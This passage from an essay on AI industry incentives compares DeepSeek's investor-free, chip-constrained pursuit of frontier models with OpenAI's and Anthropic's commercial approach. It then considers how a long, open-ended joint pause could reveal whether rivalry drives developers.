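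DeepSeek therefore pursued capability without the pressure from investors that OpenAI was under. This shows that a developer can aim for the frontier without that pressure, although it may still be what keeps OpenAI there. DeepSeek also faced a serious obstacle in US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Liang said in 2024 that the company's real problem was these restrictions, not money. DeepSeek responded by finding ways to train and run models with less computing power. This is some evidence of plasticity toward capability, though a company that only wanted lower costs would have done much of the same work.

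OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and charge for them, while DeepSeek gave away models it could have tried to sell. If we had looked only at American developers, we might have concluded that any company near the frontier has to pursue revenue hard. DeepSeek could put that off because a hedge fund paid its bills, so its behavior may reflect its funding as much as its aims.

The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek differs from OpenAI in country, access to chips and size as well as ownership. It also still competed for researchers and attention with other Chinese companies that were releasing strong open models. We would learn more if DeepSeek came to depend on outside investors while little else changed. If it then closed its models and raised its prices, the investors would be the likely cause. If it kept giving its best models away, Liang or the organization he built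 would be a better explanation.

To test the influence of rivals, we would need something like the shields on the beetles, which blocked the signal and left the rest of the animal alone. A joint pause like the one Altman raised in September 2026 would come closest, because it would relieve several developers of pressure from one another at once. A company that had been pursuing the frontier only because of its rivals could then move people and computing power to other work, while a company with its own reasons to get there would keep preparing for its next large training run. The pause would have to be long and have no set end date, since a company that expected the race to resume in three months would prepare for it whatever its motives.
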